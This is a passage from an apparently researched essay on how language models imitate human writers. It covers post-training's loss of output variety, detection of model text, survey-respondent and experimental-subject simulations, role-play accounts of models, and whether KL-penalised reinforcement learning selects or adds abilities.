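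These experiments are strong evidence that post-training reduces variety, because each comparison starts from the same base model. They are weaker evidence about how well models imitate people. People asked for a random number also favor 7 and avoid repeats, so a model can become less random by becoming more like a person. West and Potts compared the models' numbers with true randomness, not with answers from a group of people. A version that outputs 7 most of the time may resemble one person's habit but be a poor match for the range of answers many people would give.

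Researchers disagree about whether different assistants also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, both within one model and across models. It reported that answers to its best-known example, "Write a metaphor involving time", fell into two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They used several methods, including labelling what each answer compares time to, and none supported the two clusters. They also criticised the original paper for using answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, since any two metaphors about time have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe. Some similarity remained under a stricter baseline. Changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, which counts against the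 original claim that only changes in training can solve the problem. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

The most useful baseline for judging imitation would be the similarity among different people's answers to the same prompt. If a hundred people also mostly compared time to a river or a thief, a model that did the same would be matching them.

### What detectors and readers can tell apart

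How easy it is to detect a base model's text depends heavily on the sampling method. In Holtzman and colleagues' data, software with access to GPT-2 Large could look for text that is too surprising, which suggests plain sampling, or too predictable, which suggests top-k sampling with a small $k$. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ nearly removes this clue but leaves another, because the sampler never chooses words outside the nucleus and people sometimes do. If 3% of the tokens in human writing fall outside the nucleus, only about one 200-token human text in 440 would stay entirely inside it.

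Human readers don't notice this. Holtzman's team used a score called HUSE, which is higher when a classifier is worse at separating human from generated text. The classifier sees only the probability the model gives to a text and people's ratings of how typical it is. Text truncated by top-k or nucleus sampling at first scored close to 0, meaning that the classifier could easily identify it, even though people preferred it. The team then mixed in 10% of the original probabilities so that no token was impossible. With this change, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and top-k with $k = 640$ scored 0.94, while plain sampling scored 0.67.

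Pillutla and colleagues also asked 214 paid raters which continuations they preferred in pairs of texts of up to 256 tokens. The raters found GPT-2 XL's text more human-like with nucleus sampling than with plain sampling. With nucleus sampling, they preferred larger models to smaller ones. MAUVE ranked the eight combinations of model and sampling method in nearly the same order as the raters (rank correlation of 0.95).

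Assistants are recognisable for different reasons. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study in which Reinhart and colleagues (2025) gave six models 500-word passages by people and had them write the next 500 words. The researchers measured 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. A classifier using these features correctly identified the author, either a person or one of the six models, 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Since the classifier also had to tell the models apart, this figure doesn't measure how well it recognised people.

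The same study found that instruction-tuned models, which have had post-training, used present participial clauses (such as "smiling at the crowd") two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations (such as "development" instead of "develop") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Many small preferences like these can together identify a text's source, though a single word is not enough.

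*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found clear stylistic differences between ChatGPT's writing and people's in all its analyses. Telling the model to write differently reduced some of these differences, but only marginally.

Assistants also bring their style into text that people wrote. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than people's own essays. When models made only minimal edits to existing essays, they still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. Human editors typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. These figures reflect assistants' style rather than failures of next-token prediction, because an editor isn't supposed to produce a random sample of human writing.

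Some comparisons show that model text differs from human writing but can't show why. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a larger vocabulary and more varied phrases than language models. In its larger collections, the phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the models' text and 870 times in people's. Pretraining, post-training and a sampling setting that favors likely words could each produce such a difference. Researchers would have to compare a base model and its post-trained version on the same prompts, using plain sampling for both, to find the cause.

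Comparing model text with human writing also requires knowing how much human texts differ from each other. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore compares the style of a model's continuation with the human original, and divides the average difference by a measure of how much two consecutive passages of human text normally differ. It also counts a model as failing if its continuations are much more uniform than people's, even if their average style is right.

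## Does a model of many writers behave like a typical person, a crowd or no one?

A model's text can look human even if it doesn't express the opinions people hold, or doesn't express them as often as people do. Researchers test this by giving models survey questions and comparing their answers with those of real respondents. A model can match people in several ways, and it may do well on one and poorly on another.

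### Average, majority, individual and crowd

Suppose 60% of people answer yes to each of ten yes-or-no survey questions, and a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their other answers. A model of these people might resemble any of four things.

| | Answers to the ten questions | If someone repeats the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average | "60% yes" to each | The same answers |
| Majority | Yes to all ten | The same answers |
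| Individual | Yes to about six | The same answers |
| Crowd | Yes to about six | Different answers each time, with 60% yes to each question overall |

No real respondent can answer like the average, because a person has to choose yes or no. A person can answer like the majority, but only $0.6^{10}$ of people, or 0.6%, say yes to all ten questions. A model that always gives the most common answer therefore gets every majority right but resembles only about one person in 165. Repeating the survey is the only way to distinguish a model that answers like an individual from one that answers like a crowd.

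Real people's opinions on different issues also tend to be correlated. Suppose the same half of a population supports both a carbon tax and stricter gun laws. A model that answers each question with a separate coin toss gets both percentages right, but about half of its simulated respondents support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in this population does.

A comparison with a survey can therefore test whether a model matches the average answer, the spread of the answers, or the correlations between one person's answers. A model that matches one of these may not match the others.

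In theory, a perfect predictor of survey transcripts could produce all four patterns, depending on how it is used. If it fills in a whole questionnaire by plain sampling, its early answers narrow down who the respondent is, and the result resembles one individual. Many questionnaires sampled separately in this way form a crowd. Always taking the most probable answer gives the majority's views in the ten-question example, and asking for percentages gives the average. Asking each question in a separate conversation produces a new respondent every time, which removes the correlations between answers.

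### Simulated voters

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used the original GPT-3, a base model, to simulate respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. For each real respondent, they wrote a short first-person backstory with details such as race, age, ideology, party and churchgoing. They measured how likely GPT-3 was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name, and did the same for two other elections.

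| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, respondents | Same vote as the matching respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% |

The averages are close, though the error was largest in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. The agreement with individual respondents is less impressive than it looks, because the backstories include the person's party. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, but assuming that they vote for their own party would probably work about as well. For independents who lean towards neither party, agreement was between 53% and 62%, not much better than chance.

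Argyle and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 reproduced the correlations between people's answers. They gave it a respondent's real answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. They measured how strongly each pair of answers was related using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1. The values for GPT-3 and for people differed by 0.026 on average. Positive and negative differences partly cancel out in that average, but GPT-3 also largely reproduced which pairs were strongly related.

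In this test GPT-3 always had eleven real answers to work from. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) instead had models fill in whole questionnaires from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey, with only each model's own earlier answers as context. For every model, a classifier could tell these questionnaires from real ones more than 90% of the time. On the election survey that Argyle's team had used, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time, although that test didn't include GPT-3.

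Eleven true answers already describe a coherent person, so the model only has to continue the pattern. A model that starts from a blank form has to produce an age, a job, an income and a family that occur together in real life. A model can be good at the first task and bad at the second, which is closer to what people usually mean by simulating a population.

### Answers that depend on the letter

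Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also asked 43 models 25 of the census questions one at a time, as multiple choice. The models, especially the smaller ones, strongly favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", small models favoured "I" instead, probably because "A" and "I" both often begin English sentences. People answering surveys tend to favour the first option, but the models favoured A even when it wasn't first.

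To remove this bias, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orderings of the options. After this adjustment, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. For example, most Americans answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months, but a base model's adjusted answer was close to an even split between yes and no. Post-trained models' answers varied more between questions, but even GPT-4's were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

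This result undermines some claims about whom models represent. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 demographic groups on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. Its score measures how far a model's distribution of answers to each question is from a group's, so it reflects averages and spread but not how one person's answers to different questions correlate.

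The base models' answers came closest to those of people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that models trained on similar snapshots of the internet imitate similar pools of writers. Dominguez-Olmedo's team found a simpler explanation. These groups' answers are the most evenly divided, so a model that answers almost at random comes closest to them.

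Santurkar's scores fit this explanation. Ada, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, scored higher than all the others for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The weakest predictor is unlikely to be the best imitator of every group. Santurkar's team checked that their results held when they changed the order of the options, but that doesn't rule out an effect of near-random answers.

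### Too little spread

Post-trained models usually have the opposite problem. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate how warmly each felt about 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies. But the ratings varied less than people's, and the relationships between respondents' characteristics and their ratings often differed from those in the survey.

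Santurkar's team found that text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. Its answers were closer to the most common views among liberals and moderates than to the real range of views in those groups. It answered like the majority in the ten-question example, so someone who compared only the most common answers would have called it highly representative of Democrats.

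*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found the same weakness when it compared simulated and real answers to 22 questions. Ranking the questions by average answer gave a fairly similar order for the model and for people (a correlation of 0.71), but ranking them by how much respondents disagreed gave a much less similar one (0.31). The average variance of the model's answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people. Two fine-tuned versions had a variance of 0.09, but a standard statistical test still found that their answers were distributed differently from people's, on 21 questions for one version and all 22 for the other.

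*Beyond Averages* (2026) reports a similar result for shopping decisions. Models reproduced reasonably well how people's preferences changed between conditions, but failed to reproduce the variation in how much people bought, particularly at the extremes. The few customers who buy twenty of an item may matter more to a shop than the average customer.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the lack of spread when one persona answered the same question repeatedly. They gave GPT-4o personas with six attributes, such as age, education and political party, and asked each persona each question 50 times. For 57% of persona-question pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time.

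If a persona stands for one person, GPT-4o is right to repeat the same answer, because people mostly don't change their minds when asked the same question twice. But if it stands for the thousands of people who share its six attributes, repeating one answer is a fault, because those people disagree with each other. If GPT-4o gives all of them the same answer, a sample of 100 personas contains much less disagreement than a sample of 100 people.

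Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o estimated public opinion more accurately when asked for it directly than when used to simulate individual respondents. They compared 100 simulated respondents with poll results on each of 100 questions, and the total variation distance averaged 0.46. When they asked GPT-4o what percentage of people would choose each answer, the distance fell to 0.22. Shuffling the options and rewording the question from one simulated respondent to the next reduced the simulation's error by 21%, but asking for percentages was still much more accurate.

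They also showed that post-training is at least partly responsible. They took the difference between the parameters of a base model and its post-trained version, and added different amounts of it to the base model. The more they added, the worse the model became at producing answers in requested proportions. At 125% of the difference, it did worse than the released post-trained model. The prompt stayed the same, so the changed parameters must have caused the decline. The base models weren't reliable either. All three that the team compared across families failed when there were five options with unequal probabilities.

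### Base models as crowds, assistants as pollsters

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they mixed up two tasks. In emulation, a model stands in for a crowd by answering as one respondent after another, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model itself states what percentage of people would choose each answer.

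They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy, each with four ordered answers. For emulation, the base models continued an interview in which a participant answered freely instead of choosing from a list, and another model sorted the replies into the four categories. The table shows the average error, which is roughly how many steps each answer would have to move along the four-point scale for the model's distribution to match people's. An even split between the four answers has an error of 0.582.

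| | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base models were better in every case at emulation, which means simulating a crowd of respondents. Two of the three post-trained models did worse at this than an even split would have, even though their temperature was raised to 1.5 to make their answers more varied. Post-training helped the two larger models with estimation, in which a model is asked what percentage of people hold each opinion. Claude Opus 4.6, an assistant tested only on estimation, had the lowest error on either task (0.267).

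The base models' lead is smaller when measured by total variation distance, which counts every wrong answer as equally bad, even one that is only a step away on the scale. By that measure, the base models beat an even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The evidence also covers only opinions about the American economy, which Pew collected in 2019, and models with at most 32 billion parameters. Developers don't release the base versions of leading commercial models, so outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds for them.

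*SimBench* (2025) seems to contradict these findings at first. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers from more than 130 countries and tested 45 models. In simplified form, their score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance between people and model}}{\text{distance between people and an even split}}\right)$$

If 80% of people choose one of two answers and the model predicts 70%, the model's distance is 0.1 and an even split's is 0.3, so the score is 67. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even split scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a post-trained model from early 2025, scored highest, at 40.8. The best base model scored 15.9, and ten models scored below 0.

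But Hu's team used a different method for each kind of model. They asked the post-trained models for percentages, but took the base models' answers from the probabilities of the answer letters in multiple-choice questions, the format in which Dominguez-Olmedo's team had found near-random answers. The scores therefore compare estimation by assistants with something close to emulation by base models, and don't show that assistants are better at acting as a crowd.

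Hu and colleagues also found that the benefit of post-training depends on how much people disagree. On questions where nearly everyone agrees, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared when disagreement was equivalent to about a 76-to-24 split on a yes-or-no question. On the most divisive questions, base models did better. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single best answer and discourages the rest. They may be right, but a base model that answers almost at random will also do well on questions where people are evenly split, even if it has learned nothing about their opinions.

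Base models are also awkward to survey. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares people and models in survey experiments with a fixed set of answers. Between 0.2% and 0.8% of people's responses were invalid, and the paper reports that base models gave far more invalid responses than post-trained ones. We would expect this because base models continue documents, and many documents that contain a survey question don't go on to answer it.

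### Simulated experimental subjects

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had models play the participants in four well-known experiments. Three came out much as they do with people, including a version of Stanley Milgram's study of whether participants obey an order to give someone electric shocks. The exception was an experiment on the "wisdom of crowds", in which people guess quantities that few of them know, such as the melting point of aluminium. Individual guesses are usually far off, but they scatter around the truth, so the middle guess can be quite good. With some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the simulated participants gave correct answers instead of scattered guesses.

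The excess accuracy means that the simulated guesses varied too little, which an experiment would miss if it checked only whether the middle guess was right. It is also evidence that these models didn't limit a simulated person to what that person would know. The chess network from an earlier section did better in this respect, because it represented a threat and still predicted a beginner's blunder. It had trained on millions of moves by weak players, labelled with their ratings, whereas few documents on the web record a random person's wrong guess about aluminium.

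The three successful replications are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experiments are famous. Milgram's results are in many textbooks, and a model may reproduce them because its training data included descriptions of them. Changing the details of an experiment reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it if the design is still recognisable.

Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to predict how people behave in experiments. Their model, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a large collection of choices from psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people it hadn't seen better than many models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Critics replied that predicting choices doesn't make it a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people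 typically manage about seven.

This test was outside Centaur's training data, so training to match human choices had not constrained its behavior there. Its success on familiar tasks is therefore evidence that it matches the distribution of human choices, but not that it matches the process by which people make them.

*SimBench* also tested Centaur, which scored 8.5, while Meta's post-trained Llama scored 16.6. Both improved on the base model. Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to represent disagreement, while Meta's version gained mostly on questions where people agree. So training on data from thousands of real participants preserved variety, but it didn't produce a good simulator of people in general.

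In *SimBench*, the five best models were most accurate on ordinary survey questions about attitudes. They were less accurate at predicting choices, such as which gamble people take or whom they would have a self-driving car spare. They often did worse than a guess that people split evenly across the answers on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, and on ratings of jokes. Post-training discourages assistants from expressing some of these traits, which may make them underestimate how many people express them. Giving models more time to reason hardly changed their scores.

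### Groups as outsiders see them

Many researchers want to simulate a particular group, such as older voters or religious minorities. Hu and colleagues compared how well five leading models predicted the answers of a whole population and of specific groups within it. Every model scored lower on the specific groups. Scores dropped by 9.9 points when the group was defined by how religious its members were, by 5.0 for political views and by 1.2 for gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

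Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American election survey and also found weaknesses with subgroups. These weaknesses matter because simulating hard-to-reach groups is one of the main attractions of the method. The models' answers were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) distinguish two ways a model can misrepresent a group. It can describe the group as outsiders see it, or it can make all its members sound alike. They tested four models on 16 identities, with 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. For several groups, the models' answers were more like the outsiders' imitations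 than the members' own answers.

This might happen because of how people write. A blind woman who posts a recipe rarely begins with "As a blind woman", while sighted journalists and novelists mention blindness when they write about blind people. Text that contains the phrase therefore comes disproportionately from sighted people, or from blind women explaining themselves to sighted people. A model that continues a prompt beginning "I am a blind woman" may predict such text accurately and still misrepresent how most blind women would answer. Adding more details about the person to the prompt may not help if people seldom describe themselves that way.

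Flattening has a different cause, since a perfect predictor that knew only a person's group would still produce the full range of that group's opinions. Evidence from Jang's team suggests that post-training removes much of this range. Grief-Albert's team found a related distortion when they compared the answers of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. The differences between groups were about twice their real size in post-trained models and about 70% of their real size in base models.

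We would expect a caricature to exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose 60% of one party and 40% of the other favour a policy. If a model gives every simulated member their party's majority view, the gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 100, and the disagreement within each party disappears. Base models make the opposite error, which is less harmful to individual groups but makes everyone too similar.

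Santurkar and colleagues found that instructing models to play a role did little to correct how unevenly they represented different groups. The researchers tried three ways of telling a model which group to represent and used the one that worked best for each question. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group, but they generally improved by a similar amount for every group, so they still represented some groups less well than others.

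### No one in particular

Researchers who use survey comparisons assume that the model gives the answers of some person or population. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds question this assumption in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a part, and of the underlying model as holding many possible parts open at once.

Their best-known example is the game of twenty questions. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly chooses the object at the start and answers about it. A language model that says "I'm thinking of something" hasn't necessarily chosen anything. It produces each answer from the text so far, which doesn't name an object, so its answers only have to be consistent with each other.

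Suppose a model is answering in a game of twenty questions and has said so far that the object is alive, is smaller than a person and doesn't fly. A cat, a frog and a rose bush all still fit. If the player gives up, the model names one of them, perhaps a frog. If the player then has the model generate that reply again, it may name a cat instead. A person who had chosen an object at the start would be lying in one of these replies, but the model isn't lying in either because it made no such choice.

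Shanahan and colleagues apply the same idea to characters. Each reply narrows the range of possible speakers, as each answer in the game rules out some objects. On this view, a model has a set of speakers consistent with the conversation, and its answer comes from whichever one sampling happens to select, so it has no stable opinion that a survey could discover.

Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who began experimenting with GPT-3 in 2020, described base models as generators of a "multiverse". A model can continue one opening in many ways, and each continuation can branch again. Janus built a tool called Loom that displays the branches as a tree, so that a user can compare continuations and choose which to extend. A reader who sees only one branch meets a particular person with particular opinions. The whole tree is more like a crowd, though a strange one, because its members share the same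 past up to the point where the sampling differed.

The twenty-questions example depends on how the model works. The network computes its predictions afresh from the text, so a choice can persist only if the text contains it or if the network would make the same choice every time. Some newer models write private reasoning before they reply. If such a model writes "the object is a frog" in its reasoning, and that reasoning remains available in later turns, the model has committed to the frog much as a person would.

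A model may also be committed to an answer without writing it down. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 10, and it answered 7 in 97% of 200 attempts. If a player asked it to think of such a number, its secret number would nearly always be 7, even though it had stored no choice. A base model with more varied predictions would fit Shanahan's description better.

### Traits that persist

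Recurring preferences would be a general objection to the view that no one in particular speaks in a model's output. If the same preferences appear across many samples and many different prompts, it seems reasonable to attribute them to the model, or at least to a character it repeatedly produces. A model could be able to write like anyone and still nearly always write like the same kind of person.

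Santurkar's team tested whether models' political and social leanings persist across topics. For each model, they found the group whose opinions it matched best overall, then calculated the share of topics, such as guns, health or religion, on which that group was also the best match. A model with a consistent outlook would score close to 1. The four base models scored between 0.56 and 0.62, and the five models trained with feedback between 0.39 and 0.58. Even text-davinci-003, which leaned liberal overall, was closest to conservatives on religion.

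These scores suggest that the models' opinions match different groups on different topics, but so do people's. For example, a liberal can hold conservative religious views. To interpret the scores, we would need to know how often a randomly chosen person matches the same group on every topic. The base models' higher scores don't show a more stable outlook either, because near-random answers will keep resembling whichever group is most divided.

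Individual answers persist much more clearly. GPT-4o's favourite numbers and its repeated answers for the same persona are stable over dozens of samples. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest one explanation, that post-training selects a single assistant character. On this account, when a user asks for a Republican's opinion, the assistant plays a Republican, so one character's idea of Republicans replaces the many who wrote the training text. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, in which post-training only narrows the model's predictions and no character is involved. Tracing whether simulated Republicans and Democrats depend on the same internal representation of an assistant could help decide between the two explanations.

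Persistence alone doesn't show that a model has a character. The preference for the letter A appeared in every model that Dominguez-Olmedo's team tested, across questions about sex, work and health insurance. It is as stable as any political leaning in these studies, but it isn't an opinion, and no writer in the corpus needs to have had it. A trait is better evidence of a character if it persists when the wording and format change, and if it predicts what the model will do in situations where the trait would change what a person does.

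## How much imitation of humans remains after post-training and machine-written data?

In the survey studies, post-trained models gave much less varied answers than base models. What else post-training changes depends on how it works, and there are two main accounts. One is that the base model already gives some probability to the answers of a careful, helpful writer, and post-training makes those answers common. If that is all it does, the model still writes as some person might have written, though no longer as people write on average. The other account is that post-training teaches the model to do things the base model would practically never have done, in which case there may be no human writer whom it is imitating.

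Programming is probably a case of selection. Base models are trained on both good and bad code, and Marks and colleagues point out that these models often write worse code than they could, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation.

### Reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

In reinforcement learning, software samples outputs from the model and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity to maximise as

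$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The number $\beta$ sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the base model. The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

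where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This follows because $J(\pi)$ can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer to a question 1% of the time, and the right answer earns one point more than any other. With $\beta = 0.2$, the probability of the right answer rises to about 60%:

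$$\frac{0.01\,e^{5}}{0.01\,e^{5} + 0.99} = \frac{1.48}{2.47} \approx 0.60$$

The table shows the result for other starting points and penalties.

| Base probability | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. The formula also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of outputs with equal rewards, so among those outputs the ideal post-trained model still imitates the writers the base model learned from. If two correct proofs earn the same reward and the base model writes one three times as often as the other, the ideal post-trained model does too.

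Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence, which gives it the same form as the formula for author inference. Marks and colleagues describe a related view, in which fine-tuning on an answer increases the weight the model puts on authors who would have given that answer. A post-trained model would then still predict text, but with different probabilities for who is writing.

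They consider this view somewhat too strong. In its favour, post-trained models mostly behave like base models outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" as plain text, it continued as if the sentence were part of a programming notebook's file. But in another test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will get a harmless task if a coin lands on heads and a harmful one if it lands on tails. The model had to continue the user's message, and it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of this test, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Post-training had changed the model's predictions even for text that the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

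The reward can also reflect the preferences of people who wrote none of the corpus. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns which of two texts people prefer and supplies the reward. Korbak and colleagues note that most such studies had recruited raters only in the United States, or only in the United States and Southeast Asia, and that raters in two of the studies agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. So this kind of post-training moves a model away from imitating writers and towards producing text that a smaller group of readers likes.

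### When the formula stops describing practice

Without the penalty, the objective is maximised by a model that puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because nothing in the objective encourages variety.

Training for mathematics and code often uses little or no penalty. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues left it out of their own training runs, then tried $\beta = 0.001$ for comparison. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the formula would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, making any correct answer with a realistic starting probability practically certain. No real training run gets there, so the formula is almost no use for predicting the result, which depends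 on which answers the model samples and when training stops.

The small penalty didn't preserve variety either. The penalised model was about as accurate as the other on a single attempt but solved far fewer problems when it had 128 attempts at each. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from the original.

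### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts.

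With so many attempts, a model might get some answers right by guessing. The researchers therefore read a base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved on a test of school mathematics. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions to two competition problems. All this supports selection, at least for these models and training methods from 2025.

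Selection still requires information that the base model's probabilities don't contain. One could try to improve a model just by "sharpening" it, which means making its likely outputs more likely. In the Canberra example, sharpening would raise the 80% towards 100%. But if 80% of writers had said Sydney, sharpening would have made the model wrong more often, whereas a reward for the right answer would have favoured Canberra. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with rewards for correct answers on mathematics, using three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Sharpening brought limited gains, and the rewards brought larger and more stable ones.

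Most of the accuracy gained in post-training can come from changing a small share of tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but used the trained version's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. A sharpening method brought no consistent gain on the same kind of problem.

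*Select and Improve* (2026), by Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, shows in a controlled setting how reinforcement learning can select among methods a model already knows. The researchers invented a form of arithmetic in which symbols stand for the numbers from 0 to 10. Solving a problem means finding either the result of several steps or the starting number that leads to a given result. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on solutions that worked forwards, one on solutions that worked backwards, and one on a random mix of both. Each copy solved about 80% of short problems. The researchers then trained the copies on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, but the mixed copy reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suits which problem. The models also got better at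 carrying out the methods they knew, but the researchers saw no new method appear.

### Evidence for new learning

Nobody knows exactly which skills a model has already learned from a web corpus, so it is hard to show that a later skill is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by pretraining small models only on problems written by a program, with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations each. Reinforcement learning never increased the share of these problems that a model could solve within 128 attempts. But on problems longer than any in pretraining, reinforcement learning with problems of 11 to 14 operations increased the share solved by up to 42%. The training problems had to be difficult but still solvable for the model.

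The models also needed some earlier exposure to a subject. When problems were set in an unfamiliar context, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning failed if that context made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but worked if it made up 1%.

A new ability can also be a combination of old ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that models learned to combine numbers into a target value using arrangements absent from their training. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, reinforcement learning strengthened separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required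 a new strategy.

Two studies claim that training took a model beyond what its base model could do. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to find information, and the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. This is a large gain, but some base models in the experiments by Yue's team needed hundreds of attempts to catch up. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a different training objective, and its model solved three problems from a mathematics competition that neither the base model nor an ordinarily trained one solved. The base model also assigned the new solutions a low probability, which is better evidence of novelty than the count of three.

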